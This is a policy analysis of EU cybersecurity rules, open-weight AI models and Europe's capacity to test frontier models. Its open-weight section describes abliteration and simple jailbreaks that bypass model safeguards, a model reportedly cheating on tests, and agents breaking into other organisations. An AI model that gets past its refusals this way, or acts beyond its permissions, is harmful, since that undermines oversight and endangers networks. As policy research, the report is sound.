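Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2 into national law. Most missed the deadline, and the European Commission began infringement proceedings by sending letters of formal notice to 23 of them. Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* dates these letters to 28 November 2024 and the next step, reasoned opinions, to 7 May 2025. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* reported that 19 states were overdue in May 2025 and eight were still overdue later that year.

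In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice, as described in The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Commission asked the court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus daily penalties until that country reports full transposition.

| Date | Member states without full transposition |
|---|---|
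| November 2024 | 23 |
| May 2025 | 19 |
| Later in 2025 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 4 |
| Early December 2026 | Probably 3 |

The Dutch law has since taken effect, on 15 August, and applies to an estimated 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies, according to Legal 500. France is close to adopting its law. According to GitLab's *Directive NIS 2*, the National Assembly passed the bill on 17 November 2026, but the Senate had approved a different version, so a joint committee still has to agree on a text. The Irish minister responsible expected to finish by the end of 2026, and Spain had announced no date by the time the Commission went to court. Ireland, Spain and France are therefore probably the three states that have yet to transpose the directive.

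France matters most because so many organisations there are left out. NIS2 should cover about 20,000 French organisations, compared with a few hundred under its predecessor. In March 2026, the French cybersecurity agency published draft recommended measures that organisations can follow voluntarily in the meantime.

The penalties may not make states act faster. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) puts Ireland's lump sum at €2.8 million, well below the €10 million that NIS2 lets authorities fine a single essential company. The Record reports that states rarely pay, because they usually pass the missing law during the proceedings and the Commission then withdraws its case.

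### The amendments proposed in January 2026

On 20 January 2026, while some states were still writing their first NIS2 laws, the Commission proposed targeted amendments to the directive. It also presented a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make states phase out high-risk suppliers. According to a summary by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, the amendments aim to increase legal clarity and make compliance easier for companies. The Record reports that, according to officials, problems with clarity and compliance had contributed to the delays in transposing the directive. The amendments would also simplify the rules on which country supervises a company that works in several, which could help with cases like Halvard's.

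The amendments were still a proposal in July 2026, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments must approve them. States would then have to change their national laws again. The amendments may save companies time and money by making the rules clearer, but neither of their stated aims is to make operators fix vulnerabilities faster.

### Late implementation or slow rules?

Good evidence supports the Commission's view that the laws mainly need implementing. NIS2 has not yet been fully applied. Austria's law took effect only in October 2026, and Sweden's detailed rules on security measures began to apply on the same day. Many operators are also slow to install patches. ENISA found IT service providers that take more than three months over critical ones. If a manufacturer releases a fix 15 days after the first attack, as Velmar did, and the operator takes another 90 days to install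 it, the operator accounts for 86% of the time during which attackers can use the flaw.

An operator could patch much faster than in the past and still be too slow. The table gives the chance that an organisation is attacked before it installs a fix, assuming that attackers reach a fixed share of the remaining unpatched organisations each day. The two daily rates are assumptions chosen to show the difference between slow and fast attackers.

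| Time to install the fix | Attackers reach 2% a day | Attackers reach 20% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 45% | 99.9% |
| 3 days | 6% | 49% |
| 1 day | 2% | 20% |

Cutting the delay from 90 days to 30 nearly halves the risk from slow attackers but has almost no effect on the risk from fast ones, for whom the delay must fall to a few days to make a difference. Real attackers do not choose victims at random, and they ignore most flaws, so the figures overstate the danger from an average vulnerability. They are more realistic for a flaw that an AI agent can exploit without supervision in a widely used router.

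This is a strong argument against a 30-day patching target, but NIS2 contains no such target. Because Article 21 refers to the state of the art, supervisors can expect more as attackers speed up. They can also give an essential organisation a binding instruction with a deadline. They must normally hear the organisation first, unless doing so would prevent immediate action against an incident. An Austrian authority could therefore have ordered the Linz hospital to install the Velmar fix within three days.

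The hospital may lack the staff or hardware to comply, and legal pressure alone will not provide them. It may have to test the fix with its medical equipment, and it cannot switch off its only router during surgery. With a second router, it could update one while the other keeps running, but someone has to pay for the extra router. The German Marshall Fund's *Cybersecurity Explainer* cites a shortage of skilled staff as a major reason organisations struggle to patch at scale.

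Faster patching also does not help before a fix exists, when other measures in Article 21 matter more. If the hospital keeps its patient records on a separate part of the network and stores backups offline, an agent that gets through the router may do only limited damage, however fast it works.

Implementation is therefore the larger gap for now, provided that it means more than following the practices common in 2022. The European Commission calls slow patching a challenge "of utmost urgency" and asks member states to address it through the NIS Cooperation Group, where they work with the Commission and ENISA. The Commission does not set a target in days. The group could recommend one for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with exceptions for equipment that cannot safely be updated that quickly, which operators would have to isolate instead.

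### When an attack overwhelms a country

Now suppose the criminal group attacks 60 hospitals in Austria and Slovenia on the same weekend. Under NIS2, this is a large-scale incident if it exceeds a state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two states. Each state must have a crisis authority and a response plan for such incidents, and the authorities coordinate through the EU-CyCLONe network. But the German Marshall Fund points out that member states keep the main responsibility for responding to incidents, which limits how quickly the EU can act.

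The Cyber Solidarity Act adds outside help through the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, the pool of vetted private companies. They send experts who contain the attack and help restore systems after significant or large-scale incidents. A country's crisis authority or CSIRT can apply for this help on behalf of any organisation in the sectors covered by NIS2, but an organisation such as a hospital cannot apply directly. EU institutions and certain non-EU countries that take part in the Digital Europe funding programme can also receive help.

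Applicants should have an answer within 48 hours. That is far too late to stop an agent that can complete an attack in three hours, but hospitals can take weeks to recover, and the experts would do most of their work during that time.

The reserve is small. In August 2025 the Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run it for three years, or about €440,000 per member state per year if shared equally. If an expert costs €1,500 a day, ten experts working for 30 days would cost €450,000, so an average state could expect roughly one such deployment a year. That would help after a serious attack on one hospital group, but not after simultaneous attacks on 60 hospitals.

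States can convert services they have not used for emergencies into preventive work. In the Action Plan, the Commission strongly encourages them to do this for vulnerability scans, automated penetration tests and risk monitoring, with recommendations on what to patch. Finding an unpatched router costs much less than rebuilding a hospital's network after an attack. But governments must decide before they know whether they will need the experts for an emergency, and a country that spends its share on scans in spring will have less help if an attack comes in autumn.

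## Open-weight models and attackers beyond the reach of regulators

The group that attacks hospitals in these examples needs a capable AI model. If it rents one from Halvard, the company may notice the attack, close the account and give the police its records. If the group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no company can do any of this.

### What a developer gives up on release

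Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it permanently loses the power to filter requests, monitor use or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

Filters are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but users can undo that training. One method, abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern inside the model linked to refusing. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

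Attackers may not need to alter an open-weight model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have found similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Decoder reports that safeguards also did not block offensive cyber work in a joint British and American test of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

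Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Legal duties on the developer of an open-weight model therefore have most of their effect before publication. A sound risk assessment has to assume that the model's safeguards are already gone.

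### How far open-weight models lag

The strongest models are still closed, which gives defenders some time to prepare. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones overall, using an index that combines many tests into one score. AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyber capabilities and two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presents a newer estimate from Epoch AI's separate index of cyber capabilities.

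| Estimate | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), longer for V4-Pro |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

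AISI gave each model five attempts at the short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. It counted the steps each model completed over ten runs of the simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the simulated-attack comparison weaker because it rests on only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

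The European Commission writes in the Action Plan that the gap is narrowing, but the evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from around three months in October 2025, as listed in its *Open-weight models*, to four in May 2026. Even if the lag stays the same, each new open-weight model gives attackers capabilities that only closed models had a few months earlier.

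AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. In one test, Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to write exploits for Google's Chrome browser, nearly matching Mythos Preview's 56. But Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had memorised much of the open source code in a different test. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model may do worse on software it has never seen, such as Velmar's. GLM-5.3 also completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

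### Whether the lag is long enough to install fixes

Suppose a new closed model, released on 1 January 2027, can find a flaw in Velmar's routers. Velmar gets access to the model after 30 days and needs another 60 to find the flaw and write a fix. Hospitals then take 90 days to install the fix, which is faster than many IT providers in ENISA's survey. They finish on 30 June, 180 days after the model's release.

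If an open-weight model catches up after four months, on 1 May, attackers can use it to find the same flaw 60 days before the last hospitals finish fixing it. If it takes seven months, until 1 August, the hospitals finish 32 days before the model arrives. But if Velmar has to wait 90 days for access, the hospitals don't finish until 29 August, which is too late even with the seven-month lag.

This calculation assumes that attackers have to find the flaw themselves, but they may be able to work it out from Velmar's fix, which comes out on 1 April. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose code changes Mozilla publishes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each and needed about $1,000 of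 computing. If attackers could do the same with Velmar's fix, the last hospitals would be exposed from 3 April, for 88 days instead of 60.

The experiment has limits. Preparation and earlier tests brought the total cost above $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Velmar does not publish its code, so attackers would have to reconstruct it from the finished update. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models can.

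### The open-source exemption and modified models

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, although they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the parameters are public. It does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model in that category carries the same safety duties as a closed one.

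It is uncertain which open-weight models the AI Act would class as posing systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai used 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train GLM-4.7 and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Both are below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes systemic risk. These models are older than GLM-5.3, and newer ones may have exceeded the threshold. A model can also qualify if it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, but one that lags them by six months arguably doesn't.

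The Commission can still designate such a model, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. If it does not, the developer has no duty under Article 55 to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The Commission should therefore consider what a model could do to European networks as well as how it ranks against its rivals. Even after newer models overtake it, a model remains just as dangerous to a hospital that hasn't patched its router.

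Someone who modifies a model can become its provider, but only if the modification is large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A criminal who retrains such a model to stop refusing harmful requests might use 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and abliteration requires hardly any training.

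Lowering the threshold would not help much, because criminals would ignore the requirement to file Model Reports. It would mostly burden legitimate users, such as a Portuguese company that adapts an open-weight model to read hospital alerts. A separate rule for anyone who publishes a version of a model with its refusals removed would address the problem more directly, although authorities could enforce it only against publishers they can identify.

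### A developer with no presence in the EU

Suppose that Orsan, a fictional developer with all its staff, servers and money outside the EU, publishes a model with systemic risk for anyone to download. Recital 97 of the AI Act lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market, so the Act applies if Orsan offers the model to Europeans. Orsan must first appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact (Article 54).

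If Orsan appoints nobody and ignores every letter, the Commission can fine it but will struggle to collect. EU countries enforce the Commission's fines against assets on their territory, and Orsan has no assets in the EU. A court in Orsan's country is unlikely to enforce a foreign regulator's penalty.

The Commission could then turn to companies it can reach, asking platforms that host the model's parameters to remove them and cloud companies that rent out access to the model to stop. If they refused, national authorities could probably order removal under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, on the ground that the model was on the market illegally. These steps would make the model harder to find and keep it out of most European businesses, but criminals could still get a copy from someone who had already downloaded it.

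These measures work better against a developer that wants European customers. In August the AI Office sent questions to some Chinese companies, and a company that sells hosted access in Europe has a reason to answer. Orsan could also release the model under a licence that forbids use in the EU. If a European company built the model into a product anyway, it would count as the provider under the Commission's guidelines. The safety duties would then fall on a company that did not train the model and may know little about how Orsan trained it.

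### Criminal law

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states, except Denmark, to criminalize attacks on information systems. It covers breaking into a system, disrupting it, damaging its data and intercepting its communications. The maximum prison sentence must be at least two years for cases that are not minor, and at least five years for disrupting systems or damaging data if the attack causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure.

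Article 7 also makes it a crime to make, sell, obtain or distribute a computer program designed or adapted mainly for such attacks, intending it to be used that way. Releasing an ordinary open-weight model meets neither condition, since the model has many uses and its developer can point to defenders as the intended users. Stripping out a model's refusals, training it on break-ins and selling it on a criminal forum probably meets both, although a defendant might argue that parameters alone are not a computer program.

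The requirement of intent protects security researchers, who need many of the same tools as criminals. It also means the directive does not fit the laboratory incidents of 2026. If an AI agent breaks into another company and nobody at its developer intended this, the directive's offences are hard to apply to anyone.

If a criminal in Vladivostok attacks the hospital in Linz, Austria has jurisdiction because the hospital's systems are on its territory. But Austrian police still have to identify the attacker, and Russia, like China, does not extradite its own citizens. Within the EU, states must operate contact points around the clock, but they have eight hours to say at least whether and when they will answer an urgent request, and the attack in Linz took only three hours.

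Open-weight models make attackers harder to identify. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves an account, a payment and a record of requests with the developer. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, investigators must rely on traces in the victim's network and mistakes the attacker makes elsewhere. But easier tools may also attract beginners, many of whom live in Europe and are careless. Criminal law works much better against them than against a professional group protected by a government.

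### Cyber sanctions

Since 2019, the Council, which represents member states' governments, has been able to sanction people and organisations for cyberattacks even when they are outside the reach of European police. It can freeze their assets in the EU, ban them from entering and forbid Europeans to give them money. The attack must come from outside the EU and have a significant effect, or a potentially significant one if it was only attempted. The Council can also sanction people who supported the attack, for instance with money or technical help.

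Sanctions require unanimity and evidence that will stand up in the EU's courts. The Council can sanction an individual without blaming a foreign state, which makes agreement easier, but it still has to connect that person to the attack. This can take years. In July 2020 the Council sanctioned those it held responsible for the WannaCry attack of May 2017, and in January 2025 it sanctioned three Russian officers for attacks on Estonia in 2020. In four years, developers would have released many generations of open-weight models.

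Sanctions hurt people most if they have property in Europe or want to travel there. They can also deter companies that sell services to attackers and need international banks. Sanctioning Orsan merely for publishing a model would be difficult to defend in court, because the Council would have to show a connection with a particular attack or attempted attack.

### Whether open weights help defenders

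Supporters of open-weight models argue that defenders need them too. Hugging Face tried to use AI to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more, as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

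Smaller states have a further reason to want these models. A national CSIRT that is not on any developer's access list can download one, keep confidential data on its own computers and rely on the model staying available. This may also save money. According to AISI, tasks that both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. Running GLM-5.2 on computers other than its developer's may cost more or less.

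There is little public evidence of serious harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, especially when no developer has a record of its use.

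The Hugging Face case is good evidence that investigators working on a break-in need a capable model that will answer them, and that it doesn't matter much if attackers have the same one. To prevent an attack, however, the defender must repair a flaw before somebody exploits it. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Giving both sides the same model helps whichever side can act on its findings sooner, which is usually the attacker when the target is old hospital software.

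Being a few months behind also matters more in security than in office work. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that "good enough" open models can handle many routine tasks, but that even a brief lead can be decisive against an opponent. A small state that relies only on open models is therefore at a disadvantage against an intelligence service with a better one. But an open-weight model is much better for that state than no model, so the case for publishing parameters is strongest for states with the least access to closed models.

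A longer delay before publication could preserve much of the benefit. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the parameters, but that is too short for most repairs. In the Velmar example, finding the flaw, writing the fix and installing it take 150 days even if access is immediate. A developer that waited five months would lose customers to faster rivals, and Orsan would refuse to wait. But the Commission could ask developers that want to sell in Europe to give national CSIRTs and major software makers access at least 90 days before publication. In the example, that is long enough for Velmar to release its fix and for hospitals to begin installing it 30 days before publication.

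## Who in Europe can test a frontier model

Early access to a model helps an authority only if its staff can test the model properly. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published test results within six days. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe around the same time, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model works but could not test it.

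### Testing for danger and testing for use

European bodies test models for two purposes. Risk evaluation measures what harm a model could do and how well its safeguards work, which helps the AI Office judge whether the provider complies with the AI Act. Defensive testing checks whether a model can do security work well, such as finding flaws or responding to a break-in. In the Action Plan, the European Commission treats them separately because they need different skills and resources.

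| | Risk evaluation | Defensive testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much damage could a skilled attacker do with this model? | Can our staff rely on this model to protect our network? |
| Model access | The version with the fewest safeguards | The version that customers get |
| Skills | Writing exploits and drawing out a model's full ability | Knowing the systems that the model will protect |
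| Computing power | High, because testers must repeat each attack many times | Usually modest |
| Test environment | Simulated networks that the model cannot leave | A realistic copy of, say, a hospital's network |

Risk evaluators need many runs because an attacker can keep trying. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts, evaluators who test the model ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. They need about 150 runs to raise that chance to 95%. At an assumed €100 a run, this costs €15,000 for one scenario. Ten scenarios, each with and without safeguards, would cost €300,000 unless the developer gives the evaluators free access to the model.

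False alarms matter more in defensive testing than in offensive testing. An attacker's agent can try every flaw that a model reports and move on from those that fail, but a hospital technician has to spend time checking each one. A model that raises many false alarms can therefore be dangerous in an attacker's hands and still be a poor tool for defenders. A model that refuses to write exploits can also look harmless in a defensive test, even though a criminal could get them with a jailbreak.

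### The AI Office

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a Member of the European Parliament and said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts of the unit's staff from the summer are slightly lower. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives 37, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36. The unit also covers chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so only some of its staff can work on cyberattacks at any one time.

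The Commission wants about 40 more people for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together had 71 in August. AP reported in July that the expansion was under way, but according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the posts should become available during 2027. Not all of the new staff will test models. One vacancy from the summer, the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), was for a lawyer.

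The AI Office has struggled to recruit. In September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. The June figure suggests that it missed that target. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, a career Commission official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, took over in January 2026.

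The Commission took about as long to find a Lead Scientific Adviser, who supports the Office's work on testing models. It advertised the post in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that it was still searching. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser.

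Pay and contracts explain much of the difficulty. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) writes that the Office's technology specialists have contracts that must be renewed every year and last at most six years. An engineer who could work at an AI company has to accept far lower pay and less job security. Some specialists have still joined, including one from Google and one from the UK institute.

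Under its new powers, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that this includes access to source code. As of early December, the Office does not appear to have used this power. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice".

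Companies can tell regulators only what they know. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that in November, Virkkunen said officials were still analysing answers to the August requests about external testing. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. ECO also reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, so their replies of 24 November may have answered these later questions. If a developer has overlooked a danger, regulators are more likely to find it by testing the model than by asking the developer more questions.

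### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but the alert does not oblige it to act.

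Alerts could be most useful for small but dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. But the panel is an advisory body with no laboratory, so its members can spot such a model only if they or colleagues elsewhere have tested it. Testing is easy with an open-weight model and hard when the developer limits access to a few selected companies.

### Outside contractors

The Commission also pays outsiders to develop and run tests. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender in six lots, opened in May 2025. According to Auftrag Select's *Artificial Intelligence Act technical assistance*, the work includes adversarial testing and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model. One lot covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing agents.

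The contract for cyberattacks, which appears to be part of this tender, went to the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and to LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported in November 2026 that they will model the risks, build evaluation tools and assess models on request. By then, about 18 months had passed since the tender opened, and Mythos had appeared. ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory audits before developers release powerful models in the EU. The contract cannot itself make audits mandatory, but it could give the AI Office better methods for checking the evaluations that providers must already give it.

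The budget is modest. Split equally, it would give each lot €1.5 million, and the €300,000 evaluation in the example above would use a fifth of that. A consultancy that helps clients adopt AI could also have business ties with the developers whose models it tests, which may compromise its independence. The Commission could reduce this risk by making contractors disclose such ties and by repeating some of their tests itself.

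### ENISA, the Joint Research Centre and national bodies

ENISA received access to Mythos in September 2026, months after the model's launch. In October it was testing models from France's Mistral AI for their ability to find, fix and exploit vulnerabilities, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). These tests can show defenders how well a model fixes flaws, and its success in exploiting them is also evidence of risk. But ENISA cannot order a developer to change anything, so the AI Office would have to act on a worrying result.

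The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, manages a platform that it could upgrade to test AI in cybersecurity. In September it opened a campus where Europe's security community can test new technologies (JRC, *JRC launches Security Research and Innovation Campus*, 2026). The JRC can provide equipment and methods but, like ENISA, cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

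National capacity is uneven. The BSI has cybersecurity expertise but did not get a model to test in April. In early 2025, France launched INESIA, an AI evaluation and safety institute that pools the work of existing French bodies, including LNE, so the cyber contract lets the Commission draw on some of the same expertise. Spain's AESIA monitors whether organisations use AI safely, which is different from testing what a frontier model can do.

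### How the UK institute works

The British government founded its institute in 2023 and has given it £100 million. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, over twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The €9 million tender is much smaller than the £100 million, although the two sums are not directly comparable because the tender excludes the AI Office's salaries.

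Farrell attributes much of the institute's success to two administrative changes. The government counts the cost of technical experts as research and development, a form of capital spending, so it can offer them double the normal civil service salary. It also approves whole classes of posts at once, so managers don't have to wait for permission for each hire.

The institute gets early access to models by agreement with developers, who came to see it as a competent partner because it ran safety tests and recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. It already had the staff and simulated networks it needed to test Mythos. Two days after it published the results, the government wrote to business leaders about the risks and what they should do.

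The weakness of this system is that a developer can stop cooperating. The UK institute cannot demand a model, order safeguards or fine anyone. The AI Office has these powers but has tested little. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the office still depended on developers to offer access in May 2026. Legal powers have since reduced that dependence, at least for models on the EU market. Officials still need skill, because if they do not know which version or tools to ask for, they may learn very little from the model they receive.

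### What the Commission plans

The Action Plan contains three measures for testing: criteria for third-party evaluators, an EU evaluation capacity and a secure testing platform.

The criteria will clarify who is qualified to evaluate models under the Code of Practice. Clear criteria would make it harder for a provider to claim that it found nobody suitable. But if the Commission sets strict criteria before Europe has enough evaluators, more providers could release models without external evaluation. The plan gives no deadline for the criteria, and the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

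The evaluation capacity should follow in 2027, after a dedicated call for applicants. It must cover cybersecurity and may also cover areas such as biotechnology, but it will not certify models. Providers could choose it as their external evaluator. The AI Office would then receive its findings, because providers must submit external evaluators' reports with the Model Report. If it operates outside the Commission, it could probably pay engineers more than EU staff rules allow, which may be its greatest advantage. Its managers would need protection from commercial pressure, because providers may prefer evaluators who find fewer problems.

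ENISA and the JRC were due to have the testing platform ready in the last quarter of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities would use it for defensive testing on cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real systems where mistakes do no damage. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. ENISA would decide who may take part and combine the results. Neither ENISA nor the JRC appears to have announced the platform's opening by early December.

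The platform will provide a place to test, but participants must arrange their own access to models and pay their own costs. A hospital that cannot get access to Mythos could still try an open-weight model on a copy of its network, but it could not find out whether Mythos would do better. Small operators may also lack the staff to run a useful test, so ENISA could help them most by publishing which models find real flaws in common hospital equipment and how many false alarms they raise.

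### Whether Europe needs its own evaluators

The European Commission considers it urgent to have some evaluation expertise in the EU, because most leading organisations that test models before release are based elsewhere. The Commission itself relies on these foreign organisations. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit, will lead the AI Office's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. One of FAR.AI's partners, SecureBio, has a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

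This division of labour is sensible for measuring what a model can do. A model that can break into a program in the UK can break into the same program in Austria, and there are too few specialists for every country to repeat every test. The UK institute also buys outside help, as DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows.

Relying on foreign evaluators is a weakness when European and foreign interests differ. The UK institute decides which models to test and what to publish, and a developer that cooperates voluntarily can attach conditions. American secrecy rules could stop an American evaluator from sharing its most worrying results. Foreign testers also have less reason to build a copy of the control software that German waterworks use.

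The case for European capacity is strongest in enforcement. If the Commission restricts a model, the provider can challenge the decision in court, where the Commission must defend its evidence. It could rely on foreign experts whom it appointed and whose methods it can explain, but a summary published by another government would be much weaker evidence. The AI Office also needs enough in-house specialists to notice mistakes by providers and contractors.

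The AI Office does not need to repeat every test the UK institute runs. Suppose the institute tests a model in 20 scenarios, and the results of two determine whether the Commission should restrict it. Repeating those two scenarios 150 times with safeguards and 150 times without would cost €60,000 at the assumed price of €100 a run. The AI Office can afford that, but it would need the British test material and a few people who know how to use it. An agreement with the UK institute to share material and exchange staff could provide both before the EU's own evaluation capacity is ready.

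## How Europe gets access to US models with cyber capabilities

The AI Office can demand a model to test it, but a hospital or a router maker that wants to use one has to ask the developer. Developers usually provide the models that are best at finding software flaws through structured access. The applicant proves who it is and describes its security work, and the developer unlocks functions that other customers cannot use. In return, the applicant accepts security rules and monitoring. The developer decides whom to admit, and in 2026 the US government began to influence some of those decisions.

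### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched its first programme for Mythos on 7 April 2026, alongside Mythos Preview, the model's first version. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members could search their own software and open source projects for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and expected members to share what they learned as far as they could.

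Semafor reported that the first group was mostly American and included no organisation based in the EU. The UK AI Security Institute did receive the model. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that these included NATO and Samsung, citing the Financial Times.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model finds flaws that people have missed for decades and can help attackers as well as defenders. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely, had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June, Anthropic added that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

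Every new member also adds some risk. Suppose a criminal has a 0.1% chance per year of taking over any one member's account. With 50 members, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is about 5%. With 200 members it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A takeover is much less serious than the theft of the model's parameters because the developer can close a hijacked account, but a few hours of access may be enough for the criminal to find a useful flaw.

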